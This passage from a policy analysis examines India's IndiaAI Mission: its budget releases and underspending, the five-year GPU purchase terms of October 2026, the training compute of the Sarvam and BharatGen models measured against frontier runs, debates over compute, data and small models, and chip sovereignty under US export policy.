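Low use also means low public spending, because the state pays its share only when approved users incur charges. By 9 February 2026 IndiaAI had received ₹400.94 crore for the entire Mission, including its datasets, training courses and startup funding. This total, reported by veda.ng from an answer to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house, is 3.9% of the five-year outlay. In the table, the yearly releases and the first revised estimate come from *IndiaAI's Absorption Ceiling*, and the budget figures come from a note by the Takshashila Institution. India's financial year runs from April to March.

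| Financial year | Budgeted (₹ crore) | Revised estimate (₹ crore) | Released to IndiaAI (₹ crore) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | n/a | 173 | 21.79 |
| 2025–26 | 2,000 | 800 | 379.15 by 9 February |
| 2026–27 | 1,000 | n/a | n/a |

IndiaAI spent ₹19.24 crore of its first year's ₹21.79 crore. For 2025–26, a parliamentary committee found that it had spent about ₹256 crore, or 32% of the revised estimate. Even if IndiaAI spends all of the 2025–26 revised estimate and the 2026–27 budget, its three-year total will be about ₹1,820 crore, leaving more than ₹8,500 crore for the last two years.

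Tarry Singh argues that the cause was administrative, because the ministry announced grants, equity stakes and milestone payments before it had the legal instruments to make them, and had to write those instruments afterwards. This is persuasive for the model builders, whose support takes several forms. It explains less about ordinary compute, where the state pays a percentage of a provider's bill and the simpler explanation is that there were few bills.

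If most of the approved users ran their projects in the same year, the Mission would run short of money while thousands of GPUs still had no user. The portal lists ₹1,325.87 crore in subsidies, which is more than three times what the whole Mission had received by February and about a third more than its budget for 2026–27.

### The October 2026 terms

Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports two responses to the idle chips, both described by unnamed officials. The government is likely to encourage providers to sell GPU time to customers worldwide at commercial rates, which providers had requested so that they could stay profitable until Indian demand grows. In the latest bidding round, which is to add 10,000 GPUs, the state will buy five years of GPU time from the winners and pass it on to startups, researchers and others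 as they apply.

Sales abroad cost the state nothing and let providers earn money from idle GPUs. Providers would have to charge foreign customers more than the L1 price, evidently so that foreign companies do not get the programme's rates. One official described the L1 price as subsidised by the government, but it is the provider's own bid, before the subsidy is deducted. The drawback is that a GPU on a long foreign contract is unavailable when an Indian user needs it. The officials did not say whether approved users would have priority.

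The five-year purchase is the larger change, because until now providers have bought their chips without any promise of revenue from the programme. The table shows what one GPU would bring in over a year at ₹115 an hour, both at the 22% use reported in March and at full use. It assumes users continue to pay 60%, which the officials did not confirm.

| Terms and level of use | Provider receives (₹ lakh) | Users pay (₹ lakh) | State pays, net (₹ lakh) |
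|---|---|---|---|
| Old terms, 22% use | 2.2 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| New terms, 22% use | 10.1 | 1.3 | 8.7 |
| Old or new terms, full use | 10.1 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

When every GPU is busy, the old and new terms cost the state the same. When most are idle, the provider loses nearly four-fifths of its possible income under the old terms and nothing under the new ones. The state's cost for the same amount of work rises almost tenfold. The state also takes on the risk that the chips become outdated within the five years.

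Providers can borrow much more easily against a five-year government contract than against a place on a list of approved suppliers, and one official said the change would help them attract investors. The Centre for Society and Policy had recommended this kind of change in July. It wanted the government to rely less on permanent price subsidies and to act as an anchor tenant, a large customer whose early commitment makes a project safe enough for private lenders.

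The purchase could cost about ₹5,040 crore, based on ten thousand GPUs running for five years (438 million GPU-hours) at ₹115 an hour. That is more than the Mission's whole compute budget of ₹4,563 crore, and the yearly cost of roughly ₹1,000 crore would take up all of its 2026–27 budget. The total also depends on the chip. At the rates one official gave as examples, it would be about ₹2,500 crore for Intel's Gaudi 2, at ₹57 an hour, and ₹7,360 crore for AMD's MI300X, at ₹168. The government could reduce the cost by negotiating a discount for the long commitment or by buying only part of each GPU's time. Neither the winners nor the final prices appear to be public yet.

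As officials described it, the guarantee covers only the new round. Owners of the 38,231 GPUs already onboarded would still depend on approved users, private customers and now buyers abroad. The state has also begun to buy hardware outright. By August 2026 it had ordered an AI system of about 1.1 exaflops (1.1 billion billion operations a second) for a government data centre in Delhi, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*. If that speed refers to 16-bit arithmetic, the system is equivalent to roughly 1,100 H100s. The state will bear the whole cost of any capacity in this system that goes unused.

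## Whether the compute is enough for sovereign models

In Indian policy, a model is sovereign if an Indian organisation builds it and trains and hosts it in India. Several models that received the programme's compute meet this definition. The largest allocation with a documented result, Sarvam's 4,096 H100s for six months, was enough to train a model on the scale of the leading models of early 2024. Training a leading model of 2026 takes about fifty times as much compute.

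### The models so far

The government had selected 20 proposals by August 2026, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*. Twelve are for large multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, and eight are for small language models. Gnani.AI has launched a speech-to-speech model, and Avataar AI has launched a video generator.

The main language models come from Sarvam and from BharatGen, a consortium led by IIT Bombay. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* and BharatGen's *Param2-17B-Thinking* give the models' sizes and training data.

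| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Training tokens | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B | 105 billion | 10.3 billion | 12 trillion | H100s at Yotta |
| Sarvam 30B | 30 billion | 2.4 billion | 16 trillion | H100s at Yotta |
| BharatGen Param2 | 17 billion | 2.4 billion | 22 trillion | H100s for 24 days |
| BharatGen Param-1 | 2.9 billion | 2.9 billion | 7.5 trillion | 512 H100s |

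The first three are mixture-of-experts models. They send each token through a few specialised parts of the network, so only the "active" parameters process it. Training and running these models therefore takes much less compute than their total size suggests.

In Sarvam's own tests, the 105B model matched open models of similar size on mathematics and general knowledge. It was weaker at fixing real software, scoring 45.0 on SWE-bench Verified against 57.6 for GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model with 106 billion parameters. Sarvam also wrote a test of Indian languages, with 110 English prompts translated into 22 languages and Google's Gemini 3 as the judge. The 105B model won 90% of its comparisons. Because the prompts were first written in English, this is better evidence that the model is fluent in Indian languages than that it knows Indian subjects.

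An outside evaluation, Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026), was less favourable. It gave the 105B model 18 on a general index, below GLM-4.5-Air (23) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (33). Sarvam's model beat GLM-4.5-Air on tasks that involve using tools, but solved only 1.5% of a set of hard problems in a computer terminal, compared with GLM-4.5-Air's 20.5%. GLM-4.5-Air activates slightly more parameters per token than Sarvam's model, but gpt-oss-120b activates about half as many, so low compute per token does not by itself explain the Sarvam model's lower score.

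Sarvam released an improved version in November 2026. Kanchwala reports in *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model* that it averaged 73.9 on eight tests of conversational agents, against 74.0 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a low-cost Google model well below the company's best. A compressed version of Sarvam's model runs on a single 96 GB graphics card. In the same article, Sarvam's co-founder, Pratyush Kumar, says the government's support was a 40% discount paid to the cloud providers. This strengthens the case that the subsidy covered 40% of Sarvam's bill rather than all of it.

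### How much compute the models took

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to calculate how to adjust the parameter. Multiplying six by the active parameter and token counts in the table gives the compute for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from its whole body of text.

- Sarvam 105B: 6 × 10.3 billion × 12 trillion = 7.4 × 10²³ operations
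- Sarvam 30B: 6 × 2.4 billion × 16 trillion = 2.3 × 10²³
- Param2: 6 × 2.4 billion × 22 trillion = 3.2 × 10²³

An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second at peak. A well-run training job achieves perhaps 40% of that, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At that rate, 4,096 H100s running for six months (15.8 million seconds) can do about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Sarvam's two pretraining runs together used less than 4% of that total, and the whole cluster could have done them in about a week.

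Some of the other 96% may have gone to work the estimate leaves out. This includes trial runs, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, and the generation of synthetic training text, on which Sarvam AI says it spent heavily. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. Mixture-of-experts models also often achieve well under 40% efficiency, and Yotta delivered the GPUs in stages. Still, a gap this wide suggests that experience, data and time limited Sarvam's first models more than the number of chips did. The company now plans much larger models.

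Even the full 2.6 × 10²⁵ is small compared with the frontier. The research group Epoch AI puts Claude 3 Opus, a leading model of early 2024, at 1.6 × 10²⁵. The largest training run Epoch knows of is xAI's Grok 4. The 2026 figure in the table is an estimate from *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The essay attributes the figure to "probably Mythos 5", an Anthropic model.

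| Training run | Operations | Share of Sarvam's six-month ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B, pretraining | 7.4 × 10²³ | 3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 60% |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 20 times |
| Leading model of 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 50 times |

At 40% efficiency, 4,096 H100s would need about 25 years for the last of these. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate a fiftyfold increase takes roughly two and a half years.

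A trillion-parameter model is more reachable than it sounds. BharatGen wants to build one, and Kanchwala reports in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model* that Sarvam does too. If such a model activated 32 billion parameters per token and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, pretraining would take 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations, or about three weeks on Sarvam's 4,096 GPUs. It would be as large as a frontier model but use only a small fraction of the training compute.

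### Why 38,000 GPUs are not one cluster

The 38,231 onboarded GPUs belong to some 15 providers, and the links between providers' sites are far too slow to train one model across them by ordinary methods. Even if all the GPUs were H100s in one hall, six months of training would yield about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations, half of what was used to train Grok 4.

Training a 105-billion-parameter model across two data centres joined by a line carrying 100 gigabits a second would leave the GPUs waiting nearly all the time. The adjustments that GPUs exchange after each step come to 210 gigabytes, at two bytes per parameter. One exchange over that line would take 17 seconds, while 4,096 H100s would take about 0.6 seconds to do the arithmetic for a batch of 16 million tokens. Inside a data centre, each server has several much faster connections. Yotta's Shakti Cloud uses InfiniBand, a network built for this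 kind of traffic. Researchers have developed training methods that exchange results less often, which could make it practical to join two sites, but these methods add risk to an already expensive run.

Sarvam's cluster is the largest that any one user is known to have trained on. Analytics India Magazine reports that BharatGen has secured 13,640 H100s, but these cannot all be in one cluster under the programme. Yotta, the largest provider, offers only 8,192 H100s, so BharatGen's total must either be spread across several providers or include GPUs used at different times. At least some are probably used at different times, because all users together had only 12,638 GPUs in March 2026. BharatGen's published models needed far fewer GPUs. At 40% efficiency, about 390 H100s could have pretrained Param2 in the 24 days it took.

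Yotta's other block, 8,192 B200s, is potentially the programme's most powerful. A B200 performs 16-bit arithmetic a little over twice as fast as an H100, so the block could deliver about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in six months, nearly five times Sarvam's ceiling. Renting it for that long would cost about ₹1,160 crore at the on-demand rate. It is unclear how many of the chips Yotta has installed.

Omprakash Subbarao of FSID CORE told Singh that a large share of the GPUs are better suited to inference than to frontier training. On paper the mix is better than that, because H100s and B200s make up 55% of the 45,081 units in the portal's table, and the H200s and MI300Xs also listed there can train large models too. The more serious limit is that half the providers offer only about 1,000 units each, often of several types.

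Foreign developers work at a much larger scale. Epoch AI puts the largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s, 360 times Sarvam's cluster. Epoch AI also reports that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was 80,000 H100 equivalents. IndiaAI's total GPU count is less than half of that 2024 record.

### Concentration, data and smaller models

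Hari Balaji of EY argues for concentrating the GPUs because "scale compounds disproportionately" in frontier models. His argument is only partly right. If 4,096 GPUs were split among forty teams, none could train a model like Sarvam 105B in a reasonable time. But even with every GPU in the programme, one team could not train a frontier model. At best, concentration would produce strong open models of the kind already available free from other countries.

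Subbarao's baseline for researchers would also need little compute. If a thousand researchers each received 5,000 GPU-hours, they would use five million, less than a third of Sarvam's allocation. His plan would give startups making products of public value an initial grant, and more if they showed results. More than 20,000 GPUs were unassigned in March, so the programme had enough chips for both Balaji's plan and Subbarao's, but the two plans would compete for subsidy money and for the few large clusters.

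In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, Sahdev (2026) argues that additional money should go to data rather than compute. He cites an analysis by Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution on compute's large share of the budget. He argues that competition between chip companies makes computing cheaper whether or not India subsidises it, while Indian-language material becomes scarcer as machine-written text fills the web and unwritten knowledge dies with the last people who hold it. He wants the state to pay for recordings in languages with little written text and to digitise court records, university theses and radio archives.

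Training text in Indian languages is scarce. Based on the breakdown in the model card *Param2 17B A2.4B Thinking*, about 16% of Param2's training tokens were labelled as Hindi or other Indian languages, while half were general English text. Tamil-800M, a small Tamil-only model described in *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), was trained on only four billion Tamil tokens.

Compute can make up for some of this. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how Nvidia generated about 2.8 trillion tokens in 22 Indian languages by having a model translate English documents. This text should help a model write fluent Tamil or Odia. But translation cannot supply knowledge of farming practices or local legal customs that no English document mentions, which is the material Sahdev most wants to save.

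His claim about prices is weaker in the short run, since Indian companies reported shortages and sharp price swings in October 2026. Recordings and compute also compete for money less than the budget share suggests. The Mission had received less than 4% of its outlay by February 2026, so it could spend much more on recordings without spending less on compute.

Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues (2026) at IIT Madras reject the race to build frontier models. In *A Frugal AI Framework for India*, they propose that a public body first define the task, ask whether it needs AI at all, and then choose the smallest model that does the job with a safety margin. Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026), in *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty*, favour small models on environmental grounds. They estimate that 1,024 H100s on India's coal-heavy grid would cause about 13,800 tonnes of carbon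 dioxide emissions a year in an inefficient data centre. The programme's limit on power overhead would cut that by at least a quarter.

The difficulty with this plan is that many small models learn from the outputs of a larger "teacher", a method called distillation, and Ravindran and colleagues acknowledge that the gains depend on the teacher. If India built only small models, it would rely on foreign companies to keep releasing large ones. That risk may be acceptable for a clinic or a crop-advice service, because a downloaded model keeps working. It is harder to accept for defence or for systems that must keep up with the newest cyberattacks. Sarvam's 105B model is a compromise between the two approaches, large enough to act as a teacher but light enough to run on one card.

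### A shortage beside idle GPUs

In October 2026, an official conceded that too few Indian users wanted GPUs, while founders complained that they could not get them. Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) quotes Sheetal Lalwani of the payments company Juspay, whose suppliers had promised GPUs in three to six months. Gokul N A, founder of the robotics company CynLr, said a card could take three or four months to arrive.

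Accounts of a GPU shortage and of idle GPUs on the portal can both be true, because they describe different markets. CynLr was ordering hardware to own, which the portal does not sell. Juspay runs open models continuously on GPUs it controls, which fits badly with a monthly application for a project. It is harder to explain why companies short of GPUs do not use the portal's idle ones.

The best-supported answer is that many startups don't need the discount at first. Rahul Agarwalla of SenseAI Ventures told Business Standard that cloud credits cover startups' compute in the first year. A startup with free credits has little reason to apply for a subsidy if it would still have to pay 60% of the bill.

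Contract length probably matters too. Agarwalla said that three-year commitments are the better way to secure capacity, but the portal's longest rental period is twelve months. A provider has good reason to prefer a three-year commercial customer to an approved user who may leave after a month, and a GPU rented to that customer would count as unused by the programme.

There is less evidence for the other explanations. The eligibility rules could exclude Juspay, which was founded in 2012 and is probably too old for the startup recognition the portal requires, but they would not exclude most young companies. Old chips seem an unlikely cause, because the programme offers recent ones and Ashish Taneja of growX ventures said that losing a quarter to delays hurts more than using a chip "a generation old". A lack of large clusters would hold back a company training a foundation model, but none of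 these founders described that problem.

### Larger systems on order

The government's own 1.1-exaflop system, equivalent to about 1,100 H100s, is too small to change how India's compute compares with the frontier. In six months at 40% efficiency, it could do about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, which is still seven times the compute used to pretrain Sarvam's two models. The state could also reserve the system for researchers without negotiating with a provider.

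IndiaAI's chief executive has said that the next phase will need more than 100,000 GPUs and has put the cost of 1,000 GPUs at ₹500–800 crore. At that price, 100,000 would cost ₹50,000–80,000 crore, five to eight times the outlay of the whole Mission. Private companies would have to pay for most of the GPUs.

Some Indian companies are preparing to deploy Nvidia's new Rubin GPUs. Business Standard's *AMI orders 9,000 NVIDIA Rubin GPUs* (2026) reports that AM Intelligence, set up by the promoters of the energy company Greenko, has placed a binding order for about 9,000 of them for Hyderabad, with delivery in early 2027. Yotta's plan is ten times larger. Business Standard's *Yotta to order 50K Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs* (2026) reports that it was in the process of ordering 50,000 Rubin GPUs and 45,000 GB300s, the most advanced chips of the previous generation. The Rubin chips and their networking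 alone would cost about $7.5 billion, roughly six times the IndiaAI Mission's outlay.

Yotta expects its new Delhi data centre to open between May and August 2027. The site's 120 megawatts would allow only about 1.3 kilowatts for each of the 95,000 GPUs, which is less than a GB300 can draw by itself. Yotta will therefore probably have to house some of them elsewhere.

If Rubin trains models 3.5 times as fast as the previous generation, as Business Standard reports, the 50,000 Rubin chips would be equivalent to roughly 400,000 H100s. A cluster of that size could complete a 2026 frontier training run in about three months. It would be the first in India large enough to do so, though by then frontier runs will need more compute. Yotta would own the cluster, so an Indian model builder would have to outbid commercial customers for time on it unless the government reserved some.

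### What sovereignty means with imported chips

Syed and colleagues define sovereign AI as the ability to govern important AI systems under national law, with enough autonomy over data, compute, model adaptation and safety controls. They treat sovereignty as a matter of degree, and by that measure India has gained the most autonomy over the models themselves. Sarvam and BharatGen can inspect, retrain and host their models without a foreign company's permission, which is impossible with a model rented from OpenAI or Google.

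India has partial control over the AI it already has but very little over how fast it can build more, because the underlying chips and software are still foreign. Nvidia designs the H100 and TSMC makes it in Taiwan. BharatGen trained Param2 with Nvidia's software, and Nvidia gave Sarvam technical support, according to Open Source For You's *Sarvam releases 30B and 105B LLMs under Apache 2.0* (2026). If supplies stopped, the installed chips and finished models would still work, but India could not expand its clusters or replace them as they aged.

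US export policy is the clearest example of that dependence. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited India, like most countries, to the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s over three years unless it obtained special authorisation. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to comply. Yotta's planned purchase would have been many times the limit. The orders of August 2026 suggest that Indian buyers expect no such cap, but they do not show what licence conditions may apply, and the US government could bring back a cap before the chips arrive in 2027.
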